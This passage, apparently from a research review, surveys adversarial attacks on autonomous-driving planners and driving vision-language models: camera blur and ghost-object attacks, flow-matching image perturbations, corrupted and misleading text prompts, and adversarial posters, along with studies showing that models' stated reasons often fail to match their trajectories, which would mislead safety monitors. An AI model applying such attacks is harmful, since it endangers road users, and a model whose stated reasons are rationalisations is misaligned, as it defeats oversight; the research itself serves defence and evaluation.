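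Across all drives, the patch lowered the score in 51% to 69% of cases, compared with 42% to 55% for a random patch. Only DiffusionDrive was clearly vulnerable. GTRS-Aug was the next most vulnerable, but noticeably less so.

Even these averages may be too high for a patch on an unfamiliar road. The main text describes a single patch for all scenes, but according to the appendix, the researchers made a new patch for each drive and tested it on scenes from that drive. Zhang and colleagues' perturbations for short videos had the same limitation.

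### Blur, interference and ghost objects in closed loop

*AD²* tested attacks on two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator, where the car's response to each attack affected the rest of the drive. The route was 1,130 metres long and had dense traffic. Both agents combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, but the attacks altered only the camera images. The attacker couldn't query the agents or see their weights.

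The researchers simulated three attacks by editing the camera images. The first imitates the blur caused by sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser. The second imitates the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference adds to an image. The third adds a faint pattern that makes object detectors find objects that aren't there, known as ghost objects.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. An agent that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The simulator ran at 20 steps a second, and the attacks altered every step, every fourth step or every eleventh step.

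| Agent and attack | No attack | Every step | Every 4th step | Every 11th step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 100 | 0.13 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Transfuser, ghost objects (ε = 4) | 100 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, strong interference | 100 | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, blur | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, ghost objects (ε = 4) | 74.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser, strong interference | 74.2 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

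With continuous blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights in the first 65% of the route. With continuous strong interference, it scored similarly low because it got stuck after about three metres, without committing any infraction.

Only blur consistently did more damage when applied more often. For the other attacks, less frequent changes were sometimes worse, and Interfuser ran out of time with no attack but got a perfect score under one of them. The researchers suggest that interference matters most when the coloured strips happen to cover something important. Chance may also explain the uneven results, because each figure comes from one route, the paper gives a single result for each setting, and small differences early in a run change the traffic the car meets later. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss as chance, but most of the smaller differences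 are not reliable.

The researchers also built a detector for altered images. It compares the views from three overlapping cameras at two consecutive steps and labels the current step as normal or as one of the three attacks. They trained it on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another, where it made no mistakes. An earlier detector, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate and had about 20 times as many parameters.

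The detector had seen examples of all three attacks during training, so its perfect score doesn't mean that it would recognise a new one. With a method that learns only what normal images look like, blur stood out, but ghost objects and interference were hard to separate from normal images. The researchers also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector, and they haven't yet connected it to a backup system that could stop the car.

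### Adversarial Flow Matching

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, assume that the attacker has partial access to the planner. Many planners process images with a transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to combine. The attacker can compute gradients through the transformer but not through the part that plans the trajectory. The researchers also write that the attacker needs to know only that the planner contains a transformer. This much weaker requirement applies only to the tests in which they made an image for one planner and used it on another.

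The attack alters an image's code in a flow-matching generative model instead of its pixels. The model learns nearly straight paths from random noise to realistic images, so it can turn the code back into an image in one step instead of many. Over 50 rounds, the attack searches for a code that moves the transformer's features as far as possible from their original values. It gives extra weight to the lower part of the image, where the road usually is, and to regions that the transformer relies on heavily. The attack limits how much the code changes, not how much any pixel changes, so the team used separate measures of visual similarity to check how noticeable the result was.

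In open-loop tests, an attack counted as successful if the planned trajectory led to a collision, left the road or deviated from the lane by more than a set distance. Success rates were 69% to 88% for TransFuser and 86% to 87% for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that produces actions from images and text. Projected gradient descent succeeded more often, 85% to 97% of the time, but its changes were much easier to see. Each image took about 6.7 seconds to make, which is too slow to attack a live camera feed.

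The attack worked far less well on a planner it hadn't been made for. Images made for SimLingo succeeded on TransFuser only 12.8% of the time. Images made for TransFuser succeeded on SimLingo 46.7% of the time, but this higher rate is hard to interpret because all six attacks in that comparison had rates between 45% and 51%. They included NCF, a colour-changing attack that had succeeded on TransFuser itself only 7% to 15% of the time. Perhaps SimLingo's trajectories often met the criterion for success regardless of the attack. Ruling this out would require results for unaltered or randomly altered images.

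The team then ran SimLingo in closed loop on ten Bench2Drive routes and altered one frame in ten. Without an attack, SimLingo completed every route with no infractions.

| Attack | Average share of route completed (%) | Average off-road rate (%) | Average collisions per route | Routes on which the car got stuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Flow Matching | 17.3 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Projected gradient descent | 23.1 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 70 |
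| Fast gradient sign method | 42.3 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 70 |
| NCF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The ranking of the attacks depends on the metric. NCF had the lowest success rate on SimLingo in the open-loop tests, at 25% to 32%, yet in closed loop it kept the car from moving. Adversarial Flow Matching most often sent the car off the road, while the two simpler gradient attacks caused more collisions. Part of that difference may arise because a car that drives further has more opportunities to hit something. Zeng and colleagues regard stalling as less dangerous than being steered off the road. That is reasonable if the car stalls at the start of a route, but not if it stops in fast traffic.

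### Whether feedback damps or compounds errors

After an altered frame, the next unaltered one shows the planner where the car has ended up. Whether that helps depends on how well the planner corrects itself. As a simple model, let eₜ be the car's distance from its intended path at step t:

eₜ₊₁ = a · eₜ + b

Here b is the push from an attack and a is the factor that multiplies the existing error at each step. If a is 0.8, the car corrects a fifth of its error at each step. The error from a single 0.1-metre push shrinks to about 0.01 metres after ten steps. Repeating the push at every step makes the error settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 metres, but repeating it at every eleventh step never takes the error beyond 0.11 metres. If a is 1.1, because the policy handles unfamiliar positions badly, the error from a single push grows to 0.26 metres in ten steps.

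The lane positions in *AD²* are consistent with the car correcting itself. Transfuser was on average 0.23 metres from the centre of its lane without an attack, 0.22 metres with blur at every eleventh step, and 0.13 metres with blur at every fourth step. Only continuous blur increased the distance, to 1.47 metres. Yet the car had two collisions with the least frequent blur and three with blur at every fourth step. Feedback seems to have corrected its steering but not its response to traffic. A car that brakes half a second late may be unable to avoid a collision, even if the next image is clear.

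SimLingo, by contrast, kept drifting further from the planned route under Adversarial Flow Matching, to well over 10 metres, even though nine in ten frames were unaltered. One possible reason is that its errors compounded, as is common in imitation learning. The two experiments used different agents, attacks and routes, so they can't show why one car recovered its lane and the other drifted away.

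*Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests feedback more directly, because its attack adds an error to the steering command instead of altering the camera image. It compares two agents that had to overtake six slower vehicles on a simulated motorway. The modular agent planned a path using a map, and a feedback controller measured and corrected the car's deviation from that path. The end-to-end agent had learned through reinforcement learning to turn images directly into steering and throttle. The attacker was another learned policy, with its own camera, that waited until the car was beside another vehicle and then tried to steer the car into it.

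Under weak attacks, the modular agent stayed closer to its path than the end-to-end agent did. Most attacks succeeded once the average disturbance exceeded about 0.6 for the modular agent and about 0.5 for the end-to-end agent, on a scale where 1 is the steering system's mechanical limit. Successful attacks took an average of 1.14 seconds against the modular agent and 0.87 seconds against the end-to-end agent. Both times are shorter than 1.25 seconds, the fastest human reaction time the team cites for complex road conditions, so a driver would have been unlikely to prevent a crash in either case.

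The modular agent had a small advantage, which may not come from its modularity. The end-to-end agent's training also rewarded speed, which could have made it steer less precisely. More importantly, a controller like the modular agent's corrects deviations from the plan. If a camera attack makes the planner choose a trajectory into a stopped car, a better controller will only follow it more accurately.

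### A geometric check after the planner

Catching a bad plan requires checking the trajectory itself before the car follows it. *Off the Rails* proposes doing this with fixed geometric rules instead of a neural network. The check could move an outline of the car along the chosen trajectory and test whether the outline would overlap an obstacle or cross the edge of the road, and whether the trajectory would require impossible acceleration. In the example with three candidates, the check would reject the trajectory into the stopped car even though the attack had given it the highest score. The system could then try the next candidate or brake.

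The researchers didn't test this defence, but they did test three ways of cleaning up the images: changing the colours, smoothing and adding noise. Smoothing reduced DiffusionDrive's loss of score from 57.8% to 33.0%, but GTRS-Dense's loss stayed between 46% and 51% with all three methods. They also suggest training the scorers to leave larger margins. Adversarial training, which uses perturbed images during training, is another way to make the scores harder to change.

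The main difficulty with a geometric check is that it needs the positions of obstacles. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, already simulates its proposed trajectories and scores them for collisions and progress. Li and colleagues report that it scored 51.3 on a hard version of NAVSIM, slightly above the 49.4 of their best combination of GTRS models. But PDM-Closed receives the true positions of other road users from the benchmark, which no real car has. If a check gets those positions from the camera under attack, the perturbation that caused the planner's error may also prevent the check from detecting the obstacle. Lidar or radar would provide a more independent source.

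The closest thing to a test is Interfuser's safety controller, which applies safety constraints before the agent sets the steering, throttle and brake. *AD²* credits this controller with Interfuser's smaller losses, but the two agents also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't run Interfuser without the controller. Even with the controller, Interfuser completed only 9% of the route under continuous blur and had two collisions. The controller also caused unnecessary stops in normal driving, which made the agent run out of time after 74% of the route.

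A check that only rejects dangerous trajectories would also fail to stop an attack like NCF, which left SimLingo stationary. A stationary car stays on the road and doesn't hit anything, so the check would have accepted every trajectory SimLingo proposed.

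## Driving models that state their reasons

The planners that DERAIL attacks return a trajectory without a reason. A vision-language-action model also outputs a reason, such as "slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle". This looks like an explanation that needs no search. It also implies the counterfactual that the car wouldn't have slowed down without the lead vehicle. Researchers can test this by changing the model's inputs or the stated reason and observing the trajectory.

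### From images to a reason and a trajectory

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the process in two steps. The input x consists of camera frames, the car's recent motion and some text. The model first generates a reason c and then a trajectory a:

p(a, c | x) = p(c | x) · p(a | c, x)

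The stated reason may not explain the trajectory, because the last factor lets the trajectory depend directly on the images and the car's motion as well as on the reason. A model could therefore learn to plan from the images and motion and make little use of the reason it has written.

Models differ in how they connect the stated reason to the trajectory. AutoVLA writes the reason and then the trajectory as one sequence of tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a language model writes a one-sentence reason, and a second network generates the trajectory from the language model's internal state. ORION's planner receives a summary vector from the language model instead of the written text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that some models derive both outputs from the same visual features without making the trajectory depend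 explicitly on the reason. In such models, the stated reason may be a rationalisation.

Standard tests compare a model's stated reason with a reference answer and its trajectory with a recorded drive, so they don't detect whether the reason reflects how the model chose its action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning that does so faithful, and distinguish it from reasoning that improves the driving. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, one with additional reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. The additional training often improved the trajectory even when the written reason stayed the same or got worse.

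Checking that a model's stated reason agrees with its trajectory doesn't show that the model used the reason to plan. The two must agree if the model is faithful, but they may also agree if it plans without using the reason and adds a sentence that fits the trajectory.

### Corrupted prompts and Alpamayo

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 with only black-box access, changing only the text input. They scrambled words, changed capitalization and added typos while keeping the intended meaning.

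In the open-loop test, the team tried up to 100 corruptions of the standard 29-token prompt on each of 195 recorded scenes. Another language model divided every reason into four parts: the object that mattered, its relation to the car, the risk it implied and the planned action. An attack on one of these parts succeeded if the part's meaning changed by more than a set threshold. An attack on the trajectory succeeded if the trajectory's average distance from the recorded drive rose by more than 1 metre.

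The table gives the success rates, along with the change in collision rate in the scenes where each attack succeeded.

| Target of the attack | Alpamayo 1: success (%) | Alpamayo 1: change in collision rate (points) | Alpamayo 1.5: success (%) | Alpamayo 1.5: change in collision rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 76.5 | −0.5 | 43.6 | +1.4 |
| Relation | 88.9 | −0.8 | 62.6 | 0.0 |
| Implied risk | 85.0 | −0.6 | 52.0 | +1.0 |
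| Planned action | 83.2 | −1.4 | 42.9 | +1.2 |
| Reason as a whole | 83.6 | −0.9 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| Reason at least twice as long | 24.8 | −2.4 | 10.2 | +5.1 |
| No reason written | 4.7 | +2.2 | 8.8 | +5.8 |
| Trajectory | 33.6 | +5.8 | 11.5 | +10.7 |

Attacks easily changed the meaning of the reasons Alpamayo 1 stated, but this did not increase collisions, even when the stated plan changed. Attacks on its trajectory succeeded less often but did more harm. Alpamayo 1.5, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, was harder to attack, though its figure for trajectory attacks is based on only about 22 scenes.

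The closed-loop test used 50 clips in a simulator and applied one random corruption at each step, without searching for the most effective one. The attack counted as successful if the car was at least half a metre further from its recorded position than in an uncorrupted run for at least four consecutive steps. It succeeded in 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. At a threshold of 3 metres, the rates fell to 32% and 20%.

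*ReasonBreak* reports top rates for attacks on reasoning of 89% in open-loop tests and 62% in closed-loop tests. The open-loop figure is for the "relation" target on Alpamayo 1, with up to 100 attempts per scene. Closed-loop rates ranged from 48% to 62% for Alpamayo 1 and from 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5. These closed-loop rates are uncertain because an appendix gives higher ones, 78% to 90% and 76% to 82% respectively, for what it describes as the same default setting.

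Some of the measured success may also be ordinary variation. If a model's output is partly random, 100 attempts might produce a different reason even with an unaltered prompt. In the closed-loop test, the team subtracted the deviation of an uncorrupted run, but this doesn't remove the differences that would arise between two uncorrupted runs.

In the simulator, successful attacks caused about three or four more collisions for Alpamayo 1. Cars that left the road or entered the wrong lane did so 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average than in uncorrupted runs. The effect on safety is harder to judge for Alpamayo 1.5 because it often left the road without any attack, and some corruptions made it do so less often.

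The researchers suggest that such corruptions could come from imperfect speech recognition. That seems unlikely for the main attack, since developers can set the standard prompt in advance. Corruption is more realistic in navigation commands, where it changed the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons in 36% to 43% of scenes and changed its trajectory in 12%.

Uncorrupted malicious prompts had little effect. Their average trajectory error was 0.84 to 0.88 metres, compared with 0.93 metres for the neutral prompt. Corrupting them raised the success rates to about the same level as corrupting neutral prompts did. The spelling and order of the words evidently mattered more than the content of the request.

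This suggests a simple defence. The team's filter converts the prompt to lower case, removes stray characters, matches misspelt words to a short list of expected ones and restores basic formatting. It reduced the attack's success rate for the reason as a whole from 83.6% to 42.8%. The remaining successes could come from errors the filter failed to repair or from random variation in the model's text. The filter does not protect against altered images.

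### When the reason changes and the trajectory does not

The most important result in *ReasonBreak* is that changes in the reason were only weakly correlated with changes in the trajectory. Many reasons changed with little effect on the trajectory, and some trajectories changed a great deal while the reason stayed nearly the same. The parts of each reason changed together, however, so the text remained coherent, and a person reading it would have had no obvious sign that it no longer matched the driving.

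A safety monitor that relies on the stated reasons would therefore raise false alarms and miss dangerous plans. An engineer who reads "slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle" also can't infer that the car would have kept its speed without that vehicle.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that the reason has no influence. A car may follow the same path whether it slows for a pedestrian or a cyclist, so a change of object needn't change the trajectory. The success criterion for trajectories also counts only increases in distance from the recorded drive, so a path that shifts from one metre left of the recording to one metre right doesn't count, even though it has moved two metres.

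A more direct test keeps the scene fixed and edits the reason. Manalu and colleagues did this with four models: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. They reversed the stated decision, replaced it with one from another scene, deleted the reason or replaced the reason with meaningless tokens. In one example, they changed "nudge left" because of a truck on the right to "nudge right" because of a truck on the left.

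A model might react to any new wording, so the team also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. For an edit T, they measured

Δ = d(T) − d(paraphrase)

where d is the distance between the trajectory after an edit and the trajectory with the original reason. If Δ is near zero, changing the meaning had no more effect than rewording it. To judge the size of the effect, they compared it with what happened when they blanked out the camera images. Changing the meaning of the reason had a small effect by comparison, across models and benchmarks.

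*CausalDriveBench*, a benchmark by Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), includes a similar test on a single scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reason with five others, including one that called for emergency braking at a red light and two that called for turns. None of them changed Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's recent motion. OpenREAD, another driving model, responded to the replacements only when they hid the images. One scene can't show how often reversing a model's stated reason leaves its driving unchanged.

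Ignoring a false reason can make a driving model safer. If the reason calls for a right turn into a wall, the model will crash if it follows the reason but not if it relies on the camera. Robustness can therefore conflict with faithful explanation. By Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition, a reason is faithful only if overwriting it changes the action to match, even when the original images support a different action. Few engineers would want a car to work this way unless they could trust its reasons.

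A model's stated reason can also be coherent when its plan depends on something else. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes models that receive the car's motion as text. In one example, the car was stationary and the written reasoning was correct, but a small sideways offset in the velocity figures made the models plan a swerve.

### Asking a model and changing its input

An engineer can test how a model would have driven if the light had been red by showing it the same scene with a red light. Asking the model what it would have done may not test its driving, because the model could answer from general knowledge of traffic rules without using whatever determines its trajectory.

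*CausalDriveBench* compares answers with trajectories. It has 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes, many of them about what would happen if part of the scene were different. It also has a reference trajectory for each of 1,000 cases in which the car should behave differently. The team tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models.

Cosmos-Reason-2, one of the general-purpose models, scored highest on the questions at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, whose language model comes from the Cosmos-Reason family, scored 36.9%. Scores below guessing are partly due to formatting, because answers that the team's software couldn't read counted as wrong.

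The researchers then gave the models the what-if premise in words and asked for a trajectory. The table shows the results for five of the driving models. A change counts as useful if it is large enough to matter and goes in the required direction.

| Model | Correct answers to questions (%) | Trajectory essentially unchanged (%) | Useful change in trajectory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 57.3 | 98.7 | 0 |
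| RecogDrive | 54.3 | 89.0 | 3.9 |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9 | 42.0 | 20.1 |
| WiseAD | 39.4 | 17.5 | 48.7 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9 | 34.0 | 16.8 |

ORION answered more than half the questions correctly but almost never changed its trajectory. WiseAD adapted its trajectory most often, though many of its answers were wrong. For Alpamayo 1.5, the scoring flagged a mismatched answer in 57.4% of the trajectory cases. Chembu's team notes that some of the model's trajectories moved in the right direction while its answer disagreed.

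Across the 13 models, answer accuracy was almost uncorrelated with error in ordinary trajectories (r = −0.1). This is weaker evidence than the table because it compares models with each other and doesn't show whether any one model's answers match its own driving.

The trajectory test is limited because it changes the premise but not the images. If the premise states that the light is red while the images show a green one, a model that keeps going may be ignoring the premise, or it may be relying on its cameras, which would usually be sensible. The benchmark therefore shows that a model's trajectory doesn't follow a hypothetical described in words, but not how the model would respond to an actual red light.

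Manalu and colleagues instead edited every camera frame to remove the object that a model had named in its reason, then had the model generate a new reason and trajectory. If the car had slowed for a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian should change both outputs. The team prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for the earlier Alpamayo and 104 for AutoVLA, and excluded edits that left visible traces of the object. From these cases and the edited reasons, they conclude that the models' stated reasons are only weakly coupled to how they drive.

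Training may strengthen the connection between a model's stated reasons and its actions. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model when its description of the scene, its justification and its action were consistent with one another. On artificially edited scenes with rare hazards, the trained model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model. This is encouraging, but a model could still earn the reward by rationalising its actions.

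### Reworded instructions

Changing an input can also test whether a model ignores differences that shouldn't matter. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) did this in *ICR-Drive* with LMDrive and BEVDriver, which follow written navigation instructions in the CARLA simulator. They kept each route, its traffic and the random seed the same and changed only the instruction. For example, "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" became "Just up ahead, take a left".

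The table gives closed-loop driving scores out of 100 on a set of short routes and on the full benchmark.

| Instruction | LMDrive, short | LMDrive, full | BEVDriver, short | BEVDriver, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 35.6 | 70.2 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrased | 55.5 | 40.8 | 61.2 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 31.3 |
| Typing errors and odd capitals | 56.0 | 45.1 | 69.7 | 42.8 |
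| Misleading | 36.8 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 34.7 |

Paraphrasing the instructions lowered LMDrive's score by 14.9 points on the short routes but raised it by 5.1 on the full benchmark. Both changes are worrying, since rewording an instruction shouldn't change the driving. The direction of the smaller effects isn't reliable, however. On the full benchmark, typing errors lowered LMDrive's score by 5.0 points when GPT-4o wrote the altered instructions, but the template-based errors in the table raised it by 9.4.

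The vague instructions are a less fair test. "Make a turn up ahead" no longer gives the direction, so a car that turns the wrong way hasn't necessarily misunderstood. The misleading instructions told the car to ignore its navigation and turn the other way. They made driving much worse on the short routes, although Alpamayo had largely ignored clean malicious prompts. Unlike Alpamayo, LMDrive and BEVDriver depend on text to know where to go.

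Most of the lost points came from unfinished routes. On the full benchmark, BEVDriver's infraction score improved under all four kinds of change because the model drove shorter distances.

### Posters that change both the description and the action

Altered images can make both a model's stated reason and its action wrong. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three vision-language drivers in CARLA with adversarial posters. In one scenario, the poster was on a bus shelter near a crossing pedestrian. In the other, it was on a billboard beside a motorway with a concrete barrier on the right.

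The attack used about 6,000 black-box queries per poster to search for an image that brought the model's text close to a target sentence. At the crossing, the target was an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear, so the search favored a false reason as well as a dangerous action. The team measured how often each model recommended the dangerous action and used a keyword search to count how often its text mentioned the hazard.

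| Model | Dangerous advice at crossing (%) | Pedestrian mentioned, without and with poster (%) | Dangerous advice on motorway (%) | Barrier mentioned, without and with poster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1 | 92.3 → 21.2 | 79.2 | 88.5 → 47.9 |
| OmniDrive | 71.8 | 89.7 → 34.8 | 75.6 | 91.2 → 58.3 |
| LeapVAD | 68.4 | 94.6 → 48.2 | 81.7 | 87.4 → 52.1 |

The models gave dangerous advice in only 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without a poster. When a poster was present, they often wrote fluent descriptions of a clear road. Their advice was consistent with those descriptions, so checking whether the two agreed would not have revealed a problem.

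In other frames, the models mentioned the hazard and still gave dangerous advice. LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and advised accelerating in 68.4%. If both figures cover the same frames, it did both in at least 16.6% of them. Some of these frames may be false matches, since a keyword search would also count "no pedestrians ahead".

These figures describe recommendations in individual frames, not collisions. The errors persisted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, which is more than three seconds at half a second per frame, so a majority vote over a few frames wouldn't have corrected them.

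In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), the same group tested whether a poster made for one model works on another. The table gives the success rates at the crossing in per cent.

| Poster made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
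| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

The study defines the transfer rate as a poster's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. It reports transfer rates of 0.73 to 0.91 at the crossing and up to 0.92 on the motorway. One entry in each scenario doesn't match this definition. At the crossing, the poster made for LeapVAD succeeded slightly more often on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD itself, so its transfer rate should be 1.01, not the reported 0.85.

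The posters transferred between models far better than the attacks that Deng's team tested on steering networks. Those attacks made small changes to pixels, while a poster can contain any pattern that fits on it. The baseline in the transfer study was a scene with no poster, so a comparison with random posters would help show how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern.

The researchers attribute 77% to 82% of the models' vulnerability to the vision encoder, the network that converts images into features for the language model. They argue that Dolphins and LeapVAD are susceptible to the same posters because their encoders are similar, and that OmniDrive's different encoder partly protects it. The success rates support this only in part, because LeapVAD's poster worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins. If most of the damage does occur in the encoder, the language model receives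 features that are already wrong, and it can then write a reason for accelerating that looks sincere but doesn't mention the pedestrian.

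## Counterfactual street scenes made with generative models

Manalu and colleagues removed the object given in a driving model's stated reason, which only tests an influence that someone has already suggested. A counterfactual search can work without a suggested influence because it looks for any small change to the input that alters the output. The main difficulty with street scenes is finding a change that people can interpret.

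### From pixels to codes

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) studied a classifier that takes one street photograph and predicts whether the car can move forward or has to stop. At 512 by 256 pixels in three colours, each photograph consists of 393,216 numbers. A search that changes those numbers directly tends to return a faint, fine-grained pattern that flips the prediction but means nothing to a person. The L∞ solution in the brake-light example was such a pattern. Changing only a few pixels doesn't reliably make the change more meaningful, as Browne and Swift's single-pixel example showed.

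The alternative is to search only among images that look like street photographs. An image generator G is a neural network that turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image resembling those it learned from. The search changes the code, the generator draws the image, and the classifier f judges the result. The best code is the one that minimises

L(f(G(z)), y) + λ · d(z, z₀)

y is the desired output, and L measures how far the classifier's output is from it. The code z₀ reproduces the original photograph, and d is the distance between the two codes. In this version λ multiplies the distance, so a large λ keeps the new scene close to the original. The gradient runs back through the classifier and then the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed.

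This is the objective that attacks and explanations share, but optimized over codes instead of pixels. A step in pixel space can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, while a step in code space is more likely to change the colour of a lamp or the look of the road surface, so most candidates remain plausible. The two generative methods that Pawelczyk's team compared worked the same way on records about people.

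Because of this restriction, if the classifier relies on something the generator can't produce, the search will miss it and return a different change. Newer methods that attack the image first and then filter the result with a diffusion model raise a similar doubt, and researchers disagree about how faithful their explanations are.

Earlier generators were also too weak for street scenes. DiVE was designed for portraits, and when Jacob's team trained it on driving images, its reconstructions were almost uniformly grey.

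### STEEX: the same layout with a different appearance

STEEX makes the generator's task easier by keeping the layout of the scene:

1. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or building.
2. An encoder computes a style code for each class, which describes how that class looks in this photograph.
3. The search adjusts the style codes over 100 steps. The distance d is the sum of the squared L2 distances between the old and new code of each class.
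4. The generator redraws the scene from the original layout and the new codes.

A traffic light can therefore turn green, or a car's brake lights can go out, but no car can move, appear or vanish. The altered scenes changed the classifier's output more than 99.5% of the time. Their FID, a measure of how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones (lower is better), was 58.8, compared with 141.6 for another method designed for portraits.

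In one scene the classifier predicted "stop". The counterfactual turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead, which left it unclear whether both changes were necessary. When the search could change only the style code for traffic lights, the classifier still switched to "move forward", although a stopped car was blocking the way. When the search could change only the buildings, green gleams on the façades produced "move forward" and red gleams produced "stop".

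A green gleam on a wall doesn't make it safe to proceed, so the classifier is wrong about the altered scene. By Freiesleben's definitions, the image is adversarial as well as counterfactual, provided the change is within the budget. That makes it more useful to an engineer, because it suggests that the classifier responds to red and green light whether or not it comes from a traffic signal. But the evidence is a few selected pictures, and the paper doesn't report how often changing the buildings alone is enough to change the classifier's output.

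### OCTET: scenes made of movable objects

STEEX can't show whether a car's position matters, and because it has only one style code for all the cars in a scene, it tends to change every car when only one is important. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions by using a different generator, BlobGAN, which builds a scene from 40 ellipses called blobs. Each blob k has five spatial values, φₖ, for its horizontal and vertical position, size, proportions and rotation, and a list of style values, ψₖ, for its appearance. A blob disappears if its size falls to zero or below, so the search can add and remove objects as well as move them.

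During training, some of the generator's blobs come to represent particular kinds of object in particular places, without anyone specifying what they should represent. The researchers removed blobs one at a time and measured which pixels changed class. Blob 30, for example, was usually a car in the middle of the image, and blob 35 a car on the right.

OCTET measures distance blob by blob:

d(z, z₀) = Σₖ ( ‖φₖ − φₖ⁰‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ⁰‖₁ )

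The superscript 0 marks the values for the original scene. The L1 distance favours changing a few properties of a few blobs, just as it concentrated the change on the lamp in the brake-light example. Here, though, it measures changes in blob properties instead of pixels. Moving a car sideways changes little more than one number, even though it alters thousands of pixels and would be a large change under any pixel distance.

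Browne and Swift hoped to find meaningful quantities inside the classifier. OCTET's blobs make the explanation readable, but they come from the generator, so they don't show that the classifier represents the scene as separate objects.

### Recovering the code of a photograph

The search has to start from the photograph's code, z₀, which must first be computed. This step is called inversion. OCTET's encoder makes a first guess, and an optimisation then improves it by minimising the sum of four terms. The first compares the reconstruction with the photograph pixel by pixel, and the second compares them using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity. The third compares the classifier's internal features for the two images, and the fourth keeps the code near the encoder's guess.

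The third term is meant to preserve the classifier's original decision. If the classifier predicts that a car can't go left because of a solid line, and the reconstruction loses the line, the decision may change before the counterfactual search begins, leaving nothing for the search to explain. According to the paper's supplementary material, 91.3% of reconstructions kept the classifier's decision with this term and 73.0% without it.

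Inversion is also the main source of unwanted differences between a photograph and its counterfactual, and the later search adds little to the perceptual distance between them. To see what changed the decision, it is therefore better to compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction than with the photograph. Inversion takes 85% of the roughly 28 seconds OCTET needs per image.

### What would stop a car from going left

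The classifier in these experiments has four separate yes-or-no outputs for whether the car could move forward, stop, go left or go right, and more than one can be "yes". It was trained on BDD-OIA, a dataset of street scenes in which each frame has its own labels. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) describes the labels, which include 21 reasons for the actions. The reasons that concern going left include obstacles in the left lane and a solid line on the left.

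In one photograph, the classifier says that the car can go left. Three searches looked for a nearby scene in which it couldn't:

- With every blob free to change, the search moved the cars parked on the left closer.
- With only a yellow car free to change, it moved that car to the left.
- With only the road free to change, it added a double line.

Each of these changes alone was enough to overturn the "yes", so that decision depended on both clear space to the left and the absence of a line that the car may not cross. Any one of the three counterfactuals on its own would have shown only part of this.

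The classifier also seems to be right about the altered scenes, because a car shouldn't cross a double line or move into a space that another car occupies. The scenes are counterfactuals without being adversarial, like the altered digits in Freiesleben's thought experiment, but here the classifier is real.

The generator was trained on ordinary street scenes and mostly produces ordinary changes, so the classifier may have odd behaviors that these images don't reveal. OCTET did find one oddity in another photograph. The car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier's output for "stop" was "no". It would have been "yes" if that car had been closer with brighter brake lights. It would also have been "yes" if a different vehicle had appeared with its brake lights on, which Zemni's team hadn't expected and thought worth investigating.

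### Using a saliency map to guide the edit

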